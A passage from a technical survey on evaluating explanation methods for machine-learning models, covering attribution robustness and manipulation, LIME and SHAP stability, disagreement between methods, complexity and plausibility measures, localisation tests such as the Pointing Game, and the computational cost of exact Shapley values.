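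The figure for random noise overstates how much the maps changed. An image of this kind has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Much of the lost overlap probably came from neighbouring pixels swapping ranks.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made explanations match any map they chose. Starting from an ordinary image x, they adjusted a copy x′ step by step to minimise

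‖φ(x′) − target map‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where g is the full list of the network's outputs. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the outputs the same, and γ sets the balance between them. A photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat photograph, and another image received a heatmap that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They tried 100 images for each of six methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients and LRP. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

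Developers can also build a model so that its explanations mislead, for example by hiding a bias, as Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) note in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*

Vascotto and colleagues study accidental changes. They generate altered inputs that resemble real data and average the robustness over them. This average suits a user who worries about measurement noise, but one who worries about manipulation needs the worst case. They also require that a good estimator give higher robustness scores for realistic changes than for unrealistic ones. Robustness does seem likely to be higher for realistic changes, but an experiment should test this, and the requirement assumes it.

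### Why small changes can have large effects

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the number of features. For example, a model with one unit computes s = g(w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of the features. Its gradient is w multiplied by the slope of g at w·x. If there are 50,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, raising every feature by only 0.001 raises w·x by 0.5, which can change the slope of g considerably.

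In this model, however, the change multiplies every feature's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking of the features stays the same. A deep network combines many units, and a small change to the input can strengthen some and weaken others, which can change the ranking.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically how the gradient can change while the score stays the same. The inputs that share a given score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the gradient turns sharply where the surface bends sharply. They prove that the gradient's direction can change by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. For ReLU networks the surface has sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound sets no limit on the change. Smoothing the explanation rounds off these corners, though it can also affect faithfulness.

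### Whether an accurate explanation has to be robust

The case for treating instability as a sign of inaccuracy can be set out in four steps:

1. Two inputs are nearly identical, and the model gives them nearly the same output.
2. The model therefore processes them in nearly the same way.
3. Accurate explanations of nearly the same processing are nearly the same.
4. If the two explanations differ greatly, at least one of them is inaccurate.

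Step 2 can fail even for a very simple model. Let s = max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two features.

| Input | Score | Gradient | Shapley values, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The inputs are about 0.014 apart and the gradients about 1.41 apart, so the Lipschitz ratio is 100. If the inputs were ten times closer together, the ratio would be 1,000, while max-sensitivity would still be 1.41. Yet both gradients are correct. For tiny changes, the score depends only on feature 1 at the first input and only on feature 2 at the second. A method that returned (½, ½) at both points would be perfectly stable but wrong about the slope.

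Ghorbani and colleagues similarly say of their own attacks that the saliency maps correctly show the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

Relative output stability makes matters worse here, because the output doesn't change and the measure divides by the tiny constant ε_min. Relative representation stability is more forgiving. For positive inputs, a network can compute the maximum as x₂ plus a ReLU unit that receives x₁ − x₂. Between the two inputs, that unit's activity falls from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%, while each feature changes by only about 1%. Dividing by the change in activity gives a result about 70 times lower than dividing by the change in the input. (The gradient also contains a zero, so the evaluator would first have to replace it with a small number to compute a percentage change.)

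However, an accurate explanation of this model can be stable. The Shapley values barely change, and their Lipschitz ratio is 1. They accurately describe average contributions rather than slopes. Either feature alone would produce nearly the whole score, so the two features share the credit almost equally.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also make a practical argument, which the example does not refute. They want an explanation to hold near an input, so that a person can use it there in place of the model. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient predicts that lowering feature 1 by 0.10 will lower the score by 0.10. The score falls by only 0.01, because feature 2 then determines the score. Instability is a useful warning that an explanation applies only to a very small region, even if it is accurate within that region.

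They leave open whether explanations should be more stable than the model. Someone debugging a model probably wants to see every influence on its output, including erratic ones. Someone using a model to learn about a disease would rather see the features that the model consistently relies on.

Stability alone is easy to achieve. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation has the best possible max-sensitivity. For example, a method that put a bright spot in the centre of every heatmap would be perfectly robust, and its heatmaps might look convincing because photographs often have their subject in the centre.

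Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore also require a method to give similar explanations in similar cases and different explanations in clearly different ones. This requirement rules out the constant heatmap, but it is too strict as a general rule. The linear model s = 3x₁ + x₂ has the gradient (3, 1) for every input, so the same explanation is correct even when the inputs are very different. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions where different cases are known to share an explanation, but an evaluator would need to know something about the model to identify those cases.

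### Guarantees for smooth models

If the instability comes from the model, a smoother model should have more robust explanations. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove this for several methods. They define a method's astuteness as

A = Pr( ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖ given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r )

where x and x′ are drawn at random from the data. Astuteness is the share of nearby pairs whose explanations differ by no more than λ times the distance between the inputs. Unlike the Lipschitz estimate, it allows for a few bad pairs.

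Suppose that, for at least a share 1 − α of nearby pairs, the model's score changes by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Khan and colleagues show that exact Shapley values then have an astuteness of at least 1 − β for λ = 2√d · L, where d is the number of features and β is at least α. The proof has three steps:

1. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two scores, one with the feature and one without it.
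2. When the input moves, each of the two scores changes by at most L times the distance, so their difference changes by at most 2L times the distance. Averaging can't increase this.
3. Combining the changes in all d features into a single length multiplies the bound by at most √d.

For the maximum of two features, L is 1 and the bound is 2√2, or about 2.8, so the measured ratio of 1 is well within it. The theorem covers Shapley values and requires only the score to be smooth. A smooth score can have a gradient that jumps, so the gradient's ratio of 100 doesn't contradict the theorem.

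If α and β are both zero, the guarantee holds for every nearby pair. Khan and colleagues prove similar results for RISE and for methods that remove one feature at a time, such as occlusion. They note that earlier work linked the robustness of LIME and SmoothGrad to the model's largest gradient.

The bound is loose when there are many features. With 10,000 features, λ is 200 times L. The model must also be smooth on inputs with features removed. These inputs can be unlike anything in its training data, which is why β can be larger than α. The theorem applies to exact Shapley values and does not cover the random error in sampled estimates such as KernelSHAP's.

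### Repeated runs on the same input

LIME's explanations vary from run to run because each run draws a new random set of altered copies of the input, so the coefficients differ slightly. These differences matter more when LIME shows only a few features, because a feature can appear in one explanation and be missing from the next.

Suppose two features have true coefficients of 0.31 and 0.30, and sampling adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each. If LIME shows only the feature with the larger estimated coefficient, it will show the wrong one in about 44% of runs. Taking four times as many samples would halve the standard deviation but reduce the error rate only to about 39%.

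Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region a different set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, then ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region and recorded the three features it selected, which varied from run to run. In several regions, LIME also favoured the features that the tree used to separate the regions over those that mattered within the region. In one region, sampling ten times closer to the input mostly corrected this.

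LIME was much more consistent on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants with risk scores for reoffending. It chose the same features in repeated runs, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues considered these explanations trustworthy. On their artificial data, however, when LIME favoured the wrong features, it often chose them repeatedly, so a user who checked only repeatability would have trusted wrong explanations.

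A user can also make any random method repeatable by fixing the seed of its random number generator. This helps with reproducing a result, but it hides the sampling error without removing it.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how much of a ranking survives random variation. They run a method many times on one input and estimate the distribution p of each feature's attribution. The distance between two features is one minus the overlap of their distributions:

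d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A method is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that all lie at least a chosen distance apart.

Suppose the attributions of three features are normally distributed with means of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The distance between the first two distributions is 0.98, and the distance between the second and third is 0.27. With a threshold of 0.8, k is 2, but only the first place is reliable because the second and third features will often swap. The measure compares the top k features with one another but not with the next feature down, so it can overstate how much of the ranking is reliable.

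A low k isn't always a fault in the method either. If the model relies on two features equally, an accurate method should not separate them.

Conti and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. For random forests, they compared the values of k as follows:

| Dataset | SHAP's k at least as high as LIME's | LIME's k at least as high as SHAP's |
|---|---|---|
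| Churn | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 74% | 36% |
| Mobile | 96% | 16% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because ties count in both columns. On the first two datasets, SHAP used enough samples to give almost the same values every time. Its advantage there depends on the number of samples relative to the number of features and may not carry over to data with hundreds of features.

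### Agreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought that the attribution values of different methods were not directly comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

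Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. As an example, suppose two methods explain the same loan decision:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 6 |
| Missed payments | −4 | 3 |
| Savings | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 1 | 4 |

Method A's top three features, ranked by absolute value, are income, missed payments and savings. Method B's are income, age and missed payments. The first four measures below use each method's top three features, and the last two use all four features.

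| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top threes | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Those with the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same rank and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the rankings | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 4/6 |

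The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input. The sampling-based methods each used enough samples for their results to stabilize, so random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement.

On COMPAS, feature agreement was higher than most of the other measures, but this means little because the data have seven features and the comparison used the top five. Any two sets of five must share at least three features, and two random sets share 71% of their features on average.

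The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected from their formulas. The first pair measures how steeply the score changes with a feature, while the second also multiplies by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. For the maximum of two features, for example, the gradient of (1, 0) and the Shapley values of (0.505, 0.495) are both right.

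Disagreement was worse on news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which ranked a few large regions of each image, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked individual pixels. Because of this difference in what was ranked, the two correlations don't show which pair is more alike.

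In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for a COMPAS model and chose which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Neither kind of reason is good evidence about the model, and intuition could lead people to reject an accurate explanation of a biased model.

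Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two proposed measuring something like faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86% of responses, which is 12 of the 14 people.

### When agreement is evidence

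If methods with different weaknesses give the same explanation, that explanation is less likely to be a by-product of any one method. Schuster and Boge accept this argument but point out that several methods can agree and all be wrong. They therefore count agreement as a sign of trustworthiness only if each method is sound by itself, meaning it treats similar cases alike and different cases differently. The methods must also have the same purpose, since an explanation of one prediction can't confirm an explanation of the whole model.

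Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a weighted linear model, and SmoothGrad averages gradients. The pairs that agreed best in Krishna and colleagues' study could therefore easily share the same errors. Agreement between LIME and integrated gradients would be more informative.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree about a model when they train it. A model trained for agreement may be more convenient to work with, but agreement between the methods used in training is then weaker evidence that their explanations are correct.

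Schuster and Boge go too far when they claim that explanations from a method that fails their conditions cannot be considered reliable. The gradient of the maximum function changes completely between two very similar inputs, so it fails the first condition, but it is accurate at both inputs. Their study is purely conceptual, and they leave open how often explanations that meet all the conditions are correct. Researchers could find out by testing the conditions on models with planted features.

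## Simplicity and agreement with human expectations

A faithful and robust explanation can still be useless to its reader. For example, an attribution for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph contains about 50,000 numbers, too many for anyone to take in one by one. Complexity is how large or spread out an explanation is, and researchers usually want it to be low. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect, and it is easy to mistake for faithfulness.

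### Measures of complexity

The simplest measure is the number of features in the explanation. This suits rules and selected words, where a feature is either included or not. It works badly for attributions, because many methods give nearly every feature a nonzero value. For example, the attributions (17, 1, 1, 1) and (5, 5, 5, 5) both include four features, although the first gives most of the weight to one.

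Bhatt and colleagues measure the spread instead. They turn the attribution into shares, ignoring signs, and compute the entropy of the shares:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|, complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if one feature has the whole attribution, and its maximum is ln d, when all d features have equal shares. For the attribution (17, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 0.85 and three of 0.05, so the entropy is 0.85 × 0.163 + 3 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.59. For (5, 5, 5, 5), it is 4 × 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.39. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of features, which is 1.8 for the first attribution and 4 for the second.

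Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. The evaluator sorts the absolute values from smallest, v₍₁₎, to largest, v₍d₎, and computes

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ [ v₍ₖ₎ / Σⱼ vⱼ ] · (d − k + 0.5) / d

A higher Gini index means a more concentrated (sparser) attribution. Chalasani and colleagues say the index is 1 when only one feature has a nonzero attribution, but their formula gives 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of features. That is 0.75 for four features and almost 1 for an image.

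| Attribution | Features named | Entropy (lower is simpler) | Effective number of features | Gini index (higher is simpler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (17, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 4 | 0.97 | 2.6 | 0.47 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 4 | 1.39 | 4 | 0 |

Entropy and the Gini index rank these four attributions the same way, but they respond differently to irrelevant features. Adding four features with zero attribution to (5, 5, 5, 5) leaves the entropy at 1.39 but raises the Gini index from 0 to 0.5. Entropy seems closer to what matters to a reader here, who still has four equally important features to consider. The usual argument for the Gini index is mathematical. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) defined six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, and only the Gini index had all six. Those properties concern lists of numbers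 in general and were not chosen to predict what people can understand.

Low complexity can also conflict with combining explanations. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two methods that return (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each explanation has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum for two features, ln 2. Bhatt and colleagues designed procedures that move towards the average without exceeding the complexity of the originals. In this example, that limit is 0, so the combined explanation can include only one feature and must omit the other method's finding.

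### What these measures miss

Entropy and the Gini index don't depend on where the values are, so shuffling the pixels of a heatmap leaves both unchanged, even if a compact patch on a chair becomes a scatter of dots. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed counting "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. A chunk can be a raw feature or something that a person recognises as a whole, such as a chair made up of many pixels. Scattering the patch on the chair into dots therefore raises the count from one chunk to many.

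A method's resolution also affects its measured sparsity. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) warn that methods working on large image regions or coarse grids can look sparser than methods that rate every pixel, without being any more selective. They also rescale each heatmap so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, a common step that can change the Gini index considerably. For example, rescaling the attribution (10, 11, 12, 13) to (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) raises its index from 0.05 to 0.42.

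A third influence is the model itself. Chalasani and colleagues kept the explanation method fixed and compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to increase its error as much as possible within a limit. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients by 0.081, while accuracy fell by only 0.57%. On a dataset of spam emails, the index rose by 0.17. Their theory for simple one-layer models gives a possible reason. Ordinary training can leave weight on many weakly informative features, and adversarial training pushes those weights towards zero. A spread-out attribution may therefore accurately describe a model that uses many features. In that case, the model needs to change, because a sparser explanation of the same model would hide what it does.

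### Explanation size and human performance

Researchers often assume that simpler explanations are easier to understand. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) says complexity measures rest on the "premise" that sparser attributions reduce mental effort, and *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) states that greater sparsity makes explanations easier to understand.

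Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how the size of an explanation affects people's use of it. They wrote sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy or calm. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact changed. The analysis included 367 of the 900 people recruited online, as most of the others had failed the practice questions.

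The experiments varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each recommendation (2 or 5), the number of newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how often each condition appeared (2 to 5 times). Among correct answers, response times changed as follows:

| Change to the explanation | Estimated extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
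| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| Naming concepts separately instead of writing them out within the rules | 8 to 13 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | No significant effect |

The ranges cover the food and medical versions. New concepts had statistically significant effects in both versions, but length had significant effects in only one. This was the food version according to the text, although the reported p-values suggest it was the medical one. Participants also rated explanations as harder to use when they were longer or had more concepts.

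None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder explanations slowed people down instead of causing errors. The study therefore supports the claim that people work through smaller explanations faster, but not that they understand the model better. The result for named concepts also suggests that simple counts of size can mislead, because splitting long rules into shorter pieces made people slower. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study that tested only the checking task, reported the same unexpected result.

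Participants had to read and apply each of these rules, whereas a person can take in a heatmap at a glance, so there is little reason to expect each additional pixel to take an extra second. Earlier findings about explanation size were also mixed. Lage and colleagues cite one study in which longer explanations made a model's house-price predictions harder to simulate, and another in which more complete explanations helped people understand accurately how a recommendation system worked.

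### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and argue that researchers should evaluate it separately from faithfulness. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations can produce a convincing reason for any prediction, but nothing in its training makes that reason match how the model reached the prediction.

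The classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose it gives "husky" a score of 0.9 whenever there is snow in the picture and 0.1 otherwise, whether or not there is a dog. One heatmap for a husky in the snow highlights only the snow, and another only the dog. Removing the snow lowers the score by 0.8, and removing the dog doesn't change it, so the first heatmap is accurate and the second is false. Most people would still prefer the second, and someone who believes it may trust a classifier that will fail on a husky standing on grass.

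Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model made the prediction. If the explanation lists previous convictions but the model relied on the defendant's neighbourhood, the judge has no reason to question the prediction.

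They draw three conclusions about how to test faithfulness:

- Evaluators should not ask people whether an explanation looks right, because people don't know how the model reasoned.
- Evaluators should not compare explanations with human-marked answers, because an explanation must also be accurate when the model is wrong.
- Evaluators should not infer faithfulness from users' performance on a task.

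The third is the least obvious, and they support it with an imaginary system. When the model is right, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would soon learn to trust only the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, so their decisions would improve. Yet the highlights would not show which words the model used, and a user study that measured only decisions could not distinguish this system from one that gave faithful explanations.

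The objection to human-marked answers doesn't apply to planted features, because researchers have confirmed that the model uses them.

Plausibility also depends on whom the evaluator asks. Dembinsky and colleagues cite studies in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and the participants' cultural background.

### The Pointing Game

Localisation measures avoid asking people about every heatmap. They compare it with a region that people have marked in advance, usually the object named by the label. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the best-known one, the Pointing Game. The evaluator finds the highest point of the heatmap and counts a hit if it lies on an object of the chosen class:

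accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Zhang and colleagues computed this for each class and averaged the results. They wanted to know how well a classifier could locate objects after training on images with labels but no marked positions, and the measure suits that purpose. *G-CAME* (2023), which proposes a method for explaining object detectors, calls it a "human evaluation metric", although people's only role is to mark the objects.

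Random guesses can score well on the Pointing Game when objects are large. Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and drew the smallest rectangle that enclosed each object. The probability that a randomly placed peak falls inside a rectangle equals the share of the image that the rectangle covers. That share averaged 0.59, so random peaks should score about 0.59, and in a trial they scored 0.61. A method that scores 0.80 is therefore only about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

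Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. On VOC07, a set of everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%, slightly above the score of one real explanation method on one network. Any compact heatmap with its peak near the centre scores a hit on most such images, so good and mediocre methods get similarly high scores. For instance, most methods that Nishankar and colleagues tested on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92.

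One way to make the test stricter is to use harder images. Zhang and colleagues also reported results for images in which the object covered less than a quarter of the area and at least one other kind of object was present. Pointing at the centre scored 42.6% on these images. Another way is to include all the points above a threshold, not just the peak. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses this version, and random maps scored close to zero on it.

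### The Energy-Based Pointing Game

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, introduced a version that uses the whole heatmap. As *SS-CAM* (2020) describes the procedure, the evaluator adds up the attribution inside the object's box and divides by the total:

energy score = Σ_inside φᵢ / ( Σ_inside φᵢ + Σ_outside φᵢ )

Suppose an image has four equal regions with attributions (6, 5, 5, 4), and the object fills the first. The highest attribution is on the object, so the heatmap scores a hit in the Pointing Game. Its energy score is 6/20 = 0.30, barely above the 0.25 that an even heatmap would get. The energy formula requires attributions that are not negative. Methods such as integrated gradients can produce negative values, so the evaluator has to drop them or ignore their signs. Ignoring the signs counts evidence against the class as evidence for it.

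A heatmap that spreads its attribution evenly gets a score equal to the share of the image marked as the object, so large boxes still raise the score that a method can get by chance. Nishankar and colleagues replaced the boxes with exact outlines of the objects, which reduced that share from 0.59 to 0.18. Several heatmaps that scored 1.00 in the Pointing Game then had only about half of their attribution on the object. Even with outlines, a heatmap doesn't have to cover the object, since a single bright dot on the husky's nose would score 1.

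### What a high localisation score shows

A localisation score well above chance shows that a heatmap tends to fall on the object that people marked. This is useful for finding objects and is evidence of plausibility, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if the evaluator also knows that the model relies on the object. In the husky example, the accurate heatmap has an energy score of 0 and the false one scores 1. A program that outlined dogs without using the classifier would also score 1. Even when a model does use the object, a heatmap on the husky's face would score well even if the model relied on the collar instead.

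A low score is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues count a heatmap for "sink" as a failure because it highlights the tap, noting that the two often appear together. But the network may well have used the tap as evidence of a sink, in which case the heatmap was right. Elsewhere in the paper, they take a heatmap for "father" that falls mostly on a child as a sign of what the classifier has learned. *G-CAME* similarly treats attribution outside the box as noise, although some of it could be context that the detector uses.

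Localisation tests faithfulness when the experiment determines which region the model must use. For example, Yona and Greenfeld paired pictures so that only one of the two determined the label. A model that labels new pairs correctly has to rely on the relevant picture, so a heatmap that highlights the other one is probably wrong.

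## Scalability and computing cost

Scalability covers how the computation needed for an explanation grows with the number of features and the size of the model, and whether the method works on a new model design at all. For example, exact Shapley values for one prediction require about a million scores from a model with 20 features, and about a billion from a model with 30.

The scalability criterion is older than LIME and SHAP. It comes from research on rule extraction, which turns a trained neural network into readable if-then rules. *The Truth is in There* (Johansson, König and Niklasson, 2004) credits it to *Rule Extraction* (Craven and Shavlik, 1999), which listed five criteria and said researchers often overlooked two of them, scalability and generality. Scalability covered both running time and whether the extracted rules stay comprehensible as networks and datasets grow, so a method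 that quickly produced 10,000 rules would have failed. Later definitions, such as the efficiency criterion of Dembinsky and colleagues, have mostly dropped the comprehensibility condition.

Johansson and colleagues also describe a trade-off, which still exists, between rule extractors that work through the units inside a network and those that use only a model's inputs and outputs. For the first kind, a unit with 20 inputs that each take three values has about 3.5 billion input combinations. Their own method, G-REX, is of the second kind, so it worked on boosted decision trees as well as neural networks. However, it searches for rules slowly, by trial and selection, and they had not yet tried it on a very large dataset.

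### How researchers measure cost

The simplest measure is the number of model calls, meaning how many times the method runs the model to explain one prediction. This count doesn't depend on the computer used, but it leaves out any work done outside the model.

Wall-clock time covers the whole computation, but it depends on the hardware and the code. Nishankar and colleagues timed 13 methods on a single graphics processor (GPU) and averaged the results over 1,000 images and up to eight models. SmoothGrad took 20.9 milliseconds and saliency took 31.9, even though SmoothGrad averages several gradients and saliency computes only one. Processing the noisy copies in parallel on a GPU might make SmoothGrad as fast as saliency, but it shouldn't make it faster, so differences of about 10 milliseconds in these timings probably mean little.

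Memory can also limit how well a method scales. To compute a gradient, a program has to keep the network's intermediate values until the backward pass, so memory use grows with the network's depth. Running 50 steps of integrated gradients in parallel takes roughly 50 times as much memory for those values as running one.

Compare-xAI, a benchmark that Belaid and colleagues published in 2022, includes a stress test that measures how running time grows with input size, which a single timing can't show. Exact Shapley values, for example, require a model call for every subset of features. At 10 milliseconds per call, the calculation takes about 10 seconds for 10 features (1,024 calls), 2.9 hours for 20 features (1,048,576 calls) and 124 days for 30 features. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would take half a second in all three cases, if each step also took 10 milliseconds.

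### The cost of each method

The table shows the work each method does for one explanation, the average time Nishankar and colleagues measured, and the model access the method needs.

| Method | Work per explanation | Average time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | One forward and one backward pass | 0.03 s | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | One forward and backward pass per noisy copy | 0.02 s | Gradients |
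| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and a backward pass to one layer | 0.03 s | Gradients and an internal grid |
| Integrated gradients | One forward and backward pass per step | 0.48 s | Gradients |
| RISE | One call per random mask, often thousands | 0.67 s | Outputs only |
| LIME | One call per altered copy | 1.49 s | Outputs only |
| Occlusion | One call per patch position | 11.01 s | Outputs only |

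The number of model calls occlusion needs depends on how far the patch moves at each step. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 16-pixel patch has 196 positions if they don't overlap, and 729 if the patch moves 8 pixels at a time. At the measured speeds, explaining 1,000 images on eight models takes about 24 hours with occlusion and under 3 minutes with SmoothGrad.

For most of these methods, the number of calls doesn't depend on the size of the model, but each call takes longer on a larger one. Score-CAM is an exception because it masks the image with each of the network's internal grids in turn. It needs one call per grid, or 2,048 calls for the last layer of ResNet-50.

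Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the slow methods bring little practical gain. But they measure quality by localisation and stability, so their comparison doesn't show whether the extra computation makes an explanation more faithful.

### Why exact Shapley values are hard to compute

The Shapley formula lists 2^d subsets, but an exact algorithm might not need to visit them all. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) gives a strong reason to think that no fast exact algorithm exists for models in general, because it would also provide a fast solution to a notoriously hard counting problem.

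Take Darwiche and Hirth's college, which admits applicants who pass an exam and meet at least one of three other conditions. There are 16 possible applicants, and the college admits 7 of them. Suppose that treating a feature as absent means averaging over both of its values. By completeness, an admitted applicant's four Shapley values add up to 1 minus the average decision, which is 1 − 7/16 = 9/16. Someone who knew only the Shapley values could work backwards:

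number admitted = 16 × (1 − 9/16) = 7

With 100 features, the same sum would count the admitted applicants among 2^100 possible ones. Counting the inputs that satisfy a logical formula is #P-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time.

The same paper proves that exact Shapley values are fast to compute for logical circuits in which the branches of an "or" can never be true together and the branches of an "and" never share a feature. Dropping either condition makes the problem #P-hard.

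*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows that computing SHAP values can be intractable even for logistic regression with independent features. The difficulty comes from the S-shaped curve that logistic regression uses to turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability. For the weighted sum alone, each Shapley value is the weight times the feature's difference from its average, φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ). A user can avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum, but the attributions are then shares of the log-odds, not of the probability.

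Exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even with a simpler baseline. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves intractability for several kinds of neural networks and for tree ensemble classifiers such as random forests, and its results cover both Shapley values with a fixed baseline and those that average over data. These are worst-case results, so a particular model may still be easy to explain exactly. Where it isn't, an approximation may be good enough.

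Sufficient reasons, the sets of feature values that guarantee a decision, are similarly hard to find. Suppose a logical formula gives the decision "no" for some input. The empty set is sufficient for that decision only if no input makes the formula true, and no known method checks this quickly for every formula. A search for a minimal set may need one such check per feature. Finding the smallest possible set is harder because the search may also have to compare many minimal sets.

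The check is easy for a single decision tree because a program only has to look at the leaves that the fixed values still allow. With 20 features and 64 leaves, a search that frees one feature at a time looks at a leaf at most 1,280 times.

### Sampling and tree structure

Sampling uses a random selection of feature orders instead of all of them. If a feature's effect on the score varies across orders with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging over 100 random orders gives a standard error of 0.02. With 20 features, this takes about 2,000 calls, or 20 seconds at 10 milliseconds each, instead of 2.9 hours. Reducing the error to 0.002 takes 100 times as many calls, or about 33 minutes.

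KernelSHAP's sampling error shrinks at the same rate, but the number of model calls also depends on how KernelSHAP fills in absent features. Each feature set takes one call with a single baseline, or 100 calls if KernelSHAP averages over 100 records from the dataset.

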